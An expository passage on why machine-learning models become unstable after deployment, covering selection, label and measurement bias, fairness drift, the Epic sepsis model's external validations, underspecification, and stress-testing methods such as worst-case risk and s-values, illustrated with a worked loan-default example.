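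Stationary data also does not guarantee that a model's performance will stay stable. Suppose that 8% of borrowers default in good years and 16% in bad years, and that each year there is a 10% chance of switching from one kind of year to the other. If the first year is equally likely to be good or bad, the process is strictly stationary, because its probabilities do not depend on the starting year. A bank that builds and tests its model in a good year will keep predicting 8%. The chance of a bad year is 10% after one year, 24% after three and 45% after ten. The model's average error therefore grows with its age, much as in the simulations by Vela and colleagues, although the process itself never changes.

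To avoid this, the bank would need either a record much longer than the typical ten-year spell of good or bad years, or an input that shows whether the current year is good or bad. Few lenders have comparable records that go back so far. The bank needs only that default rates within each income group stay close to the model's predictions while it uses the model. Past data can make that more or less plausible, but the bank finds out whether it is true only as the loans come due.

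## Biased data as a source of unstable performance

Even if the economy does not change, a model can fail from its first day of use because its training data misrepresented the cases it handles.

### Statistical bias and unfair treatment

"Bias" has two meanings. In statistics, predictions are biased if they are too high or too low on average, as when a model predicts an 8% default rate for a group in which 11% default. In ordinary speech, bias means treating some people worse than others without good reason. Dupont and colleagues note that statistical bias can lead to unfair treatment but is neither sufficient nor necessary for it.

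Suppose a model overstates every applicant's risk by one percentage point, and the bank raises its cutoff for refusing loans by one point. The model is statistically biased, but the bank makes the same decisions as it would with a correct model. Now suppose the predictions of 5% for steady earners and 20% for irregular earners are exactly right, and the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. It turns away all 200 irregular earners, including the 160 who would have repaid, and none of the steady earners. The predictions have no statistical bias, but many people would call the result unfair, especially if irregular incomes are more common in one ethnic group.

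Statistical bias becomes a problem for stability when its size depends on something that can change, such as who screens loan applicants or which scanner produces an image. A constant bias doesn't make a model unstable. If a credit model always overstates risk by one point, the bank can subtract the point.

### Selection bias in the loan example

In the loan example, 20% of borrowers with irregular income default. Suppose the rate is that low only because staff screened these applicants by hand and turned down those who seemed likely to struggle to repay. Without the screening, 35% of the irregular earners who apply would default. The bank then drops the screening and relies on the model, but still lends to 800 steady earners and 200 irregular ones.

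Predicted: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08

Actual: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11

| | With screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 8% | 8% |
| Actual default rate | 8% | 11% |
| Brier score | 0.070 | 0.088 |
| Best possible Brier score from income type | 0.070 | 0.0835 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.75 |

As in the recession example, the AUC rises even though the predicted probabilities have become less accurate.

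An ordinary test could not have revealed the problem, because the test loans had passed through the same screening as the training loans, so 20% of the irregular earners among them defaulted too. An out-of-time test would not have revealed it either while the screening continued.

Selection bias is therefore a distribution shift between the borrowers in the records and the borrowers the model will be used on. If staff had rejected applicants at random within each income group, the records would contain too few irregular earners but the right default rate for them, which is a covariate shift. Staff instead used information the model lacks, so the default rate for a given type of income differs between the two populations. This shift has the same form as concept drift, although nobody's behavior has changed, and monitoring the applications will not detect it for the same reason.

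### Estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long tried to correct for the rejected applicants missing from their repayment data. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) describes *reject inference* as a set of techniques that assign outcomes to rejected cases. Every such technique relies on an assumption about people whose repayment the lender never observed.

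Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, set out the possible assumptions using the theory of missing data. Let X be an applicant's recorded inputs, y the outcome, and a = 1 if the bank approved the loan. Outcomes are *missing at random* if

P(a | X, y) = P(a | X)

This means that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded inputs would default at the same rate. The assumption is reasonable if a documented scoring rule made every decision. When it fails, outcomes are *missing not at random*. It fails if bank staff overrule the score because of something outside the model's inputs, such as a court judgment for debt. It can also fail if a new privacy rule forces the bank to drop an input that an earlier model used.

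Suppose the staff rejected half of the irregular earners who applied. If the overall default rate is 35%, the rejected half must have a default rate of 50%, because 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.35. The bank doesn't know the rejected half's rate, and its estimate of that rate depends on its assumptions.

| Assumption about rejected irregular earners | Assumed default rate | Estimate for all irregular earners who apply |
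|---|---|---|
| They resemble the approved ones | 20% | 20% |
| They would all default | 100% | 60% |
| They are 2.5 times as risky as the approved ones | 50% | 35% |

The third assumption is an example of *parceling*, in which an analyst raises the default rate for rejected applicants by a chosen amount. It gives the right answer here only because the multiplier is right, and nothing in the loan records shows what the multiplier should be. The Heckman model instead estimates the approval decision and the outcome together, which allows for a hidden factor that affects both. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, it did poorly when staff rarely overruled the scoring model and well when they overruled it in more than 20% of cases.

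The only direct check is to lend to some applicants the bank would normally reject. If the bank approved 100 of the rejected irregular earners at random, it would expect 50 defaults and could estimate their default rate with a standard error of five percentage points. Few lenders are willing to pay for this, but Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo approved in the usual way.

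Selection may not explain the whole difference. The dataset also includes 18,047 rejected applicants, and even if all of them had defaulted, the default rate across all approved and rejected applicants would have been only 58%. Either the dataset leaves out many rejections, which would fit Monedo's historical approval rate of 20% to 40%, or the random sample differs from the other applications in some other way.

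Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to check methods for testing and training models. Testing on approved loans alone gave an AUC that was off by about 0.12. As an alternative, they gave each rejected applicant a random outcome, based on the default probability from an existing scoring model, calculated the AUC, and averaged the results over many draws. This reduced the error to about 0.01, but it depends on having a reasonable source of probabilities. The bank in the loan example would gain nothing by drawing outcomes from its own model, which assigns rejected irregular earners the same 20% default probability as approved ones.

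Better training data helped less than better testing. The team's own method worked best, raising the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817. It adds to the training data only those rejected applicants who differ moderately from approved ones and whose outcomes a simple model can predict confidently. Treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter lowered the AUC to 0.668. The team therefore considers better testing the more promising use of data on rejected applicants.

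### X-ray models that recognized the data source

Selection can also create shortcuts when developers collect positive and negative cases in different places. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several research groups reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

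The models did well on held-out images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. The first test did not reveal the problem because its positive and negative images also came from different places. DeGrave and colleagues then ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models lost as much performance, so complexity did not explain the loss. The loss also remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

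They found some of the shortcuts by editing images. X-rays carry a small marker that shows the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. Pasting in the marker style common in positive images raised the predicted odds of Covid-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

Testing a model at another hospital is a better check, but it can still miss a shortcut. The position of the patient's body differed between positive and negative images in both the American and the Spanish data, so a model could rely on position and still pass the test. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on outside data, even though the positive and negative cases came from the same region.

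Later researchers have tried to find such problems before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one shortcut. They detected telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The classifiers can rule out only the shortcuts they were trained to detect. One of the three datasets without these differences came from the same Spanish image bank as DeGrave and colleagues' positive cases.

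*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, presents free software that checks large image collections and flags images for a person to review. It also warns that shortcuts are not limited to Covid-19 and that adding more data does not necessarily remove them.

### Health costs as a measure of health need

*Label bias* means that the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters. The best-known case concerns software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the software's risk scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the program. At that score,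 Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted patients' medical costs for the next year well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' needs.

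The model would have passed a test on held-out patients, because the test labels were also costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed even a conventional check of whether it was a valid measure, because it reliably measures how much care people use.

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same patients with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. People usually quote the 46.5% figure, but it assumes that the hospital already knows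 how ill everyone is, so 26.7% is closer to what a new label would achieve in practice.

In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reported that the AEquity method could detect the biased label from only 1,024 patients and help choose a fairer one. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels. Such a method can only choose among recorded outcomes. Diagnoses are also biased, though less so, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer of them.

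A model trained on a biased label can still predict that label with stable accuracy. The software could have predicted costs equally well for ten years while understating Black patients' needs throughout. Label bias makes performance unstable when the relationship between the label and the real goal changes. If a new clinic made care easier to get, costs would rise among people whose health had not changed, and the same score would then correspond to a different level of need.

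### Measurement bias

*Measurement bias* is systematic error in a model's inputs. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* (2026) gives the example of pulse oximeters, clip-on blood-oxygen sensors whose accuracy varies with skin color. It also notes that hospitals order lactate tests, which help doctors recognize sepsis, more often for some groups than for others. A model that uses the results has less information about some patients.

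A held-back test set contains readings from the same devices as the training data, so a model can learn to work around their errors and still do well on the test. The errors harm performance when the devices or procedures change. Suppose the bank's staff used to verify each applicant's type of income, but applicants now enter it themselves on a website, and half of the 200 irregular earners call theirs steady. The model's input then lists 900 steady earners and 100 irregular ones.

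Predicted: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.065

The actual default rate is still 8%, because the borrowers are the same people. If applicants had always entered their own type of income, the model would have learned a 6.7% default rate for people who report a steady income, since 60 of those 900 default. Its predictions would have been right on average, though less informative.

Models that read medical images have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* (2026) describes an MRI model that did worse on images from scanners not made by GE. *Artificial intelligence-driven precision management of Helicobacter pylori* (2026) reports that models for reading endoscopy images lose much of their accuracy in community clinics, because most developers train them on selected high-quality images from advanced centers.

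### Fairness at a new hospital

Developers can train a model to make errors at similar rates for different groups of patients, but those rates may diverge at other hospitals. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They defined the *fairness gap* as the difference between two groups in how often the model misses disease.

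Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. The models had also learned to recognize patients' age, sex and race from the images, and those that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps. Several training methods that discourage models from using this information as a shortcut closed the gaps on Boston data with little loss of AUC.

Models with a high AUC in Boston still tended to have a high AUC at other hospitals, but fairness carried over much less reliably. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. In five of them, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak.

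An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), breaks down the gap at a new hospital:

new gap = old gap + change in the first group's error rate − change in the second group's error rate

In one example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford missed disease at almost the same rate in women and men, with a gap of −0.1 percentage points. On images from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, and the gap grew to 3.2 points. Before deployment, the developers could have measured the original gap but not the two increases, which depend on the new hospital's patients and equipment.

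Equalizing error rates can also make predicted probabilities less accurate for some groups. In recognizing X-rays with no sign of disease, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups. The loan model's predictions are correct for both income groups, but with a cutoff of 10%, the bank refuses every irregular earner who would have repaid and approves every steady earner who would have repaid. If the model instead predicted 8% for everyone, the bank would treat both groups alike, but the prediction would be 12 points too low for irregular earners and 3 points too high for steady ones. When default rates differ between groups, only a model that predicts every outcome perfectly can have both correct probabilities and equal error rates.

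### Fairness drift

Fairness can also change over time at the same hospitals. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) defines *fairness drift* as performance drift that differs between groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) measured it in records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tracked the models' performance from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and adjusted the other copy's predicted probabilities whenever calibration across all patients worsened, which happened two to six times per model.

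The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three unchanged models. The adjustments brought the gap back to near its original size in the readmission model, reduced the increase in the model for deaths and made no difference in the pneumonia model. Accuracy also fell further for Black patients than for White patients in the pneumonia model. The adjustments improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap between them. Each adjustment applied the same formula to everyone, so it could not target an error that affected only one group.

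A performance gap between groups can shrink because the model gets worse for one of them. In the unchanged pneumonia model, calibration worsened for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap narrowed. Adjusting the model mostly helped men, who made up 91% of the cases, and left a larger gap than in the unchanged model. A hospital that tracked only the gap would therefore have preferred the unchanged model, even though it performed worse.

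Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, and each quarter's data included few women. The individual trends are therefore uncertain, but the study gives good reason not to rely on a single fairness check before deployment.

### Whether data can be free of bias

Data can be free of bias only with respect to a particular population and purpose. The loan records represent a bank's borrowers only if the bank keeps screening irregular earners by hand. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) similarly say in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* that robustness is meaningful only if one specifies what the model is robust against. In one of their examples, a model tells sea turtles from tortoises by the blue water in the background, which is useful for photographs of wild animals but misleading for photographs from a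 zoo.

The population also has to be defined narrowly enough. SCORE2, a European calculator for the risk of heart disease, uses the average risk in each of four regions. According to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025), it performs worse in the Netherlands for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. A calculator that is accurate on average for a region can still be wrong for many people in it. A requirement that "the data must be unbiased" is therefore incomplete until it specifies the people, the decision and the acceptable size of error. EU law partly does this by tying its data requirements for high-risk systems to the system's intended purpose.

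Reducing bias can make a model less stable. A common correction is *reweighting*, which counts each training case in proportion to

w = share in the target population ÷ share in the training data

Suppose the bank has 1,000 past loans, 20% of them to irregular earners, and expects these borrowers to make up half of its future lending. Each irregular earner's loan gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 and each steady earner's loan a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted loans that would give the same precision is

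(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² ÷ 1,562.5 = 640

If irregular earners made up only 2% of the past loans, the figure would fall to about 78. The bank would have corrected the mix of borrowers, but its estimates would rest largely on 20 people, so a new sample could give a very different model. Reweighting also leaves any bias from the hand screening in place, because the weights depend only on recorded inputs. Kozodoi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their experiments, where removing a little bias improved predictions considerably but trying to remove too much made them worse.

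In other cases, removing a source of bias makes performance more stable. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a model for other hospitals using only the original hospital's data. Across 42 settings, the models that encoded the least information about patients' age, sex and race had smaller fairness gaps at the new hospitals than the models with the smallest gaps at the original hospital. This is probably because the link between these characteristics and disease varied between hospitals. Where a characteristic directly affects the disease, as sex does for breast cancer, removing it would discard information that is useful at any hospital.

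## Testing a model under many scenarios before deployment

Several of the models described so far passed an ordinary test and then failed. The Covid-19 models did well on held-out X-rays, and the loan model's test loans had gone through the same hand screening as its training loans. Developers can find more of these failures before deployment by testing on data that differ from the training data in ways that matter for the intended use.

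### From random hold-outs to stress scenarios

The tests below run roughly from weak to strong.

| Test | What differs from the training data | Example for the loan model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | Nothing but chance | A random tenth of the same loans | Later changes and flaws that all the records share |
| Out-of-time | The period | Loans from the following year | Conditions that did not occur that year |
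| Another site | Place, people and procedures | Loans from another region | Flaws that both sites share |
| Named subgroups | The mix of cases, one group at a time | Irregular earners under 30 | Groups that nobody thought to name |
| Constructed stress scenarios | Whatever the tester chooses | Past loans with default rates doubled | Scenarios that nobody chose |

No test on the list replaces the ones above it. For example, a model that does well in another region this year may still do badly next year.

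Subgroup tests take little extra work because developers can run them on data they have already set aside. They catch errors that cancel out in the average. Suppose the loan model predicts that 5% of steady earners and 20% of irregular earners will default, but the actual rates are 7% and 12%. For 800 steady earners and 200 irregular earners, the model predicts 40 + 40 = 80 defaults. The actual total is also 80 (56 + 24), even though the model is wrong about both groups.

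But subgroups are small, so their results are less precise. Hoeffding's margin of error, which was 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 test cases, is 9.6 points for a subgroup of 200. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a model is equally good for every group and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a bank that runs 20 independent checks has a 64% chance of at least one.

Liu (2025), in *An Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts Enhances Trustworthy AI*, suggests a way to find some of the groups that nobody thought to name. The method fits a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions about a case's inputs, to predict how large the model's error will be. The branches with the largest predicted errors are groups to examine more closely. The bank should then test those groups on new data, because a search through many groups will turn up some that did badly by chance.

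### The Epic sepsis model at other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that continually updates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine. Its AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients for each case found.

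Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The gap reflects both the new hospital and the researchers' different measure of success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to that of the US public health authorities and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

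The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a later study of 77,000 adult patients at the same hospital, in which the model's performance depended heavily on when it made its predictions. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis, since patients receive blood cultures and antibiotics only once they show symptoms.

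All three comparisons used the same hospital and the same model, so much of the weakness did not depend on moving to a new site. Epic could have looked for it in its own data by scoring only the predictions that came early enough to help.

Performance also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that, across several of Epic's prediction tools, AUCs were lower and more variable in external validations than in the company's own figures.

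### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a set of decision trees instead of the original regression, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same systems. The new version kept most of its advantage when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90.

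Despite the improvement, results still differed considerably between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another site's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, or raise many more alerts. Even with the right local threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The test also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

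Because all four systems adjusted the model, the study provides no evidence about how it would perform without local data. The study also took place after the new alerts had gone live. The alerts may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, and this could have made the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

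A hospital can avoid this problem with a *silent trial*, in which the model scores real patients but nobody treating them sees the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in Massachusetts General's health system before the system decided whether to use the second version. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition they had trained the model on, 0.94 under one based on a federal quality measure and 0.85 under one that public health officials use for surveillance. The AUC varied almost as much across these definitions as it did across the four health systems in the other study, so the choice of sepsis definition can affect measured performance about as much as the choice of hospital.

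Their subgroup results also show why the overall AUC should be interpreted carefully. Under the training definition, the AUC was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, the group with most of the sepsis cases. Two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and very few of them had sepsis. Ranking those people below patients ill enough to be admitted is fairly easy and raises the overall AUC, so the lower figure is more useful to a doctor deciding which admitted patients to watch.

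As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

### Models with equal test scores

Two models can have the same test score but behave differently in new conditions. Suppose every irregular earner in the bank's records borrowed from the north branch and every steady earner from the south branch. A model that predicts 20% for irregular earners and 5% for steady ones makes the same predictions as a model that predicts 20% for the north branch and 5% for the south. Both have a Brier score of 0.070 on any random hold-out. If the bank later assigns customers to branches at random, in the same proportions, the income model still scores 0.070, but the branch model scores 0.0772, which is worse than predicting 8% for everyone. The branch model's AUC also drops to 0.5.

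D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Nothing in the procedure then favors a model that will work elsewhere, even if one exists. This differs from the case of the Covid-19 models, where relying on differences between the two image collections improved the test score. In the branch example, the shortcut brings no advantage, and an arbitrary detail of training determines whether the model uses it.

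To find out how common this is, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only the *random seed*, the number that sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the distorted ones.

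The researchers found the same pattern in medicine. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease performed similarly on images from the four types of camera in the training data. On images from a fifth type, their AUCs varied more, and two versions with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras differed clearly in calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from the fifth type, but the researchers estimated that chance alone was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

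This problem affects simple linear models as well as large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Genetic variants often occur together, so each model used a different set of variants, one from each related cluster. The models all did about equally well on British participants in a large health study. Their results varied much more on participants from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135.

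A hold-out test cannot distinguish between such models, so D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests aimed at the behavior a particular use requires. Besides tests on subgroups and shifted data, they describe *contrastive* tests, which change one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when it should not. If the bank changes only the branch code on an application and the predicted risk jumps from 5% to 20%, it has found the shortcut without waiting for customers to move. Testers apply similar perturbations to language-model agents.

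A stress test's result therefore applies to one trained model, not to the method that produced it. If the bank retrains the loan model on the same data with a new seed, it has to repeat the test. It could also train twenty versions and keep the one that does best under stress, but it would then need a new stress test to evaluate that version, for the same reason that a test set loses its value once it has influenced the design.

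### The worst loss within a set of shifts

Testing a model at another site requires data from that site, which may be expensive or unavailable. Testers can instead use their existing test data to work out how badly the model could do if conditions changed within certain limits. They choose a set of possible changes and look for the highest loss the model would have under any of them.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes a way to test a model under many scenarios by searching for the part of the test data on which it performs worst. The tester divides the variables into *immutable* ones, Z, whose distribution must stay the same, and *mutable* ones, W, whose distribution may change for given values of Z. Everything else depends on Z and W as before. The tester also chooses what fraction of the data to keep, 1 − α. A smaller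 fraction allows a larger shift.

The method then estimates the average loss μ(W, Z) for each combination of the chosen variables and keeps the cases with the highest values. The result is the *worst-case risk*:

worst-case risk = max over h of E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)] ÷ (1 − α), where E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α

Here h is the fraction of cases that the tester keeps for a given combination. The condition on the right requires the tester to keep the same fraction of cases for every value of Z, which prevents the immutable variables from shifting.

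Suppose the type of income in the loan example is mutable, nothing is immutable and the test keeps half the data. Irregular earners have the higher average loss, so the worst 500 borrowers are all 200 irregular earners and any 300 steady ones. Irregular earners make up 40% of this group, as in the earlier covariate-shift example, so the model's Brier score on this group is again 0.0925.

The selection uses only income, so the default rate within each income group stays the same. If the tester had also made the outcome mutable, the worst half would have included all 80 defaulters.

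Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a sepsis model they had developed at one hospital. They asked how accurate the model would be if doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for different patients, while demographics and the rate of sepsis stayed the same. The hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients, and a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. The worst 39% of the first hospital's data also had a 23% ordering rate, and the model's accuracy on that data was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

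This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between two hospitals in the same network. The worst case is also only a limit on how badly the model might perform, so the model could have done much better at the second hospital without contradicting the estimate. The description of the worst cases may be more useful. The model did worst where ordering the test was only weakly linked to having sepsis, so a reviewer could warn hospitals that test nearly everyone.

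If the tester chooses too small a fraction, the worst-case scenario can be absurd. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors order a test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. Since 27% of the sick patients go untested, a subsample smaller than 27% can consist entirely of untested sick patients and tested healthy ones, which makes the worst case a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

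Thams and colleagues instead describe each shift with a number that a doctor can interpret. They write the probability of ordering a test in terms of its *log-odds*, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and add an amount δ:

new log-odds = old log-odds + δ

With δ = 1, the testing rate rises from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. The tester can set a different δ for each group and limit the size of each. The tester can then reweight past cases to estimate the loss for any δ, but the estimate becomes unreliable when a few cases carry most of the weight. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic function of δ, which they can estimate from the original data and maximize quickly. The approximation is good only for small shifts.

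The researchers tested the method on artificial images of faces, for which they could generate new data and check the answer. The model predicted each person's gender, and the shifts changed how often features such as baldness and lipstick appeared in different groups. Within the limit the researchers set on the size of the shifts, the shifts they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. When they made the limit four times as large, the average drop was 23 percentage points. Whether the model looks robust therefore depends heavily on the limit the tester chooses.

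### The smallest shift that breaks a limit

In the other approach, the tester decides what loss would be unacceptable and looks for the smallest shift that causes it. The tester doesn't have to set a limit on the shift. This approach suits a bank that has already written a tolerance into its stability requirement.

It needs a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A common choice is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If p₀ is the original share of each kind of case and p the new share, it is

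D = sum over all kinds of case of p × ln(p ÷ p₀)

It is zero if nothing changes and grows as the shares move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, use this divergence to measure the stability of a statistical result. They look for the closest distribution at which some quantity θ reaches zero and define

s = e^(−D)

where D is the divergence of that distribution from the original. An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough, and a value near 0 means that only an enormous one would do. They also define a *directional* version, in which only the distribution of chosen variables may change and everything else keeps its old relation to them.

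For the loan model, θ can be the Brier score minus the highest score that the bank will accept. Suppose this limit is 0.0925 and only the income mix may change. If q is the share of irregular earners, the Brier score is

(1 − q) × 0.0475 + q × 0.1600 = 0.0475 + 0.1125q

It reaches 0.0925 when q = 0.045 ÷ 0.1125 = 0.40. The share of irregular earners has to double from 20% to 40%, and the divergence is

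D = 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) = 0.277 − 0.173 = 0.105 nats

The s-value is e^(−0.105) = 0.90. The corresponding mix is the same as in the worst half of the data, because the two approaches are inverse ways of answering the same question.

The bank can use the 0.105 nats to check whether chance could produce such a mix. If the true share of irregular earners is still 20%, the probability that 100 new borrowers include 40 or more of them is at most e^(−100 × 0.105), or about 1 in 35,000. The bank can therefore rule out an unlucky sample, but the calculation does not measure how likely the market is to change.

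Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating an s-value above 0.6 as a sign of instability, which would classify the loan model as unstable. For this model, the cutoff corresponds to a rise in the share of irregular earners from 20% to about 67%, a very demanding standard. They add that a threshold should generally depend on the shifts people expect. A bank whose share of irregular earners has never moved by more than five points could reasonably accept an s-value of 0.90, but not if it were about to advertise to freelancers.

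The calculation assumes that default rates within each income group stay the same. If steady earners begin to default more, the bank can exceed its limit without any change in the income mix. With a default rate of d among steady earners, the Brier score is 0.034 + 0.72d, which reaches 0.0925 when d is about 8.1%. In the earlier example of concept drift, the rate rose well above that, to 10%, while the income mix shifted by zero nats.

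| What may change | Smallest change that brings the Brier score to 0.0925 | Divergence | s-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income mix only | Irregular earners: 20% to 40% of borrowers | 0.105 nats | 0.90 |
| Steady earners' default rate only | 5% to 8.1% | 0.007 nats | 0.993 |
| Income mix and both default rates | Default rates: 5% to 7.2% (steady) and 20% to 24.5% (irregular); irregular earners: 20% to 20.8% of borrowers | 0.005 nats | 0.995 |

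The last row gives the general s-value, which allows every share to change. The required divergence is about a twentieth of that required when only the income mix changes, and almost all of the change is in the default rates. A bank that tested only the mix would greatly overestimate how much change it could withstand.

Reweighting of this kind has a limit that the worst-case method of Subbaswamy and colleagues shares. It can make existing cases more or less common but cannot create new ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where events occur that never appear in an emergency department's records. A measure that Blanchet, Cui, Li and Liu published in 2024 partly addresses this by allowing the inputs themselves to change. Liu describes it as the lowest total cost of raising the loss to a chosen threshold, where

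cost = θ₁ × (changes to inputs) + θ₂ × (changes to how much each case counts)

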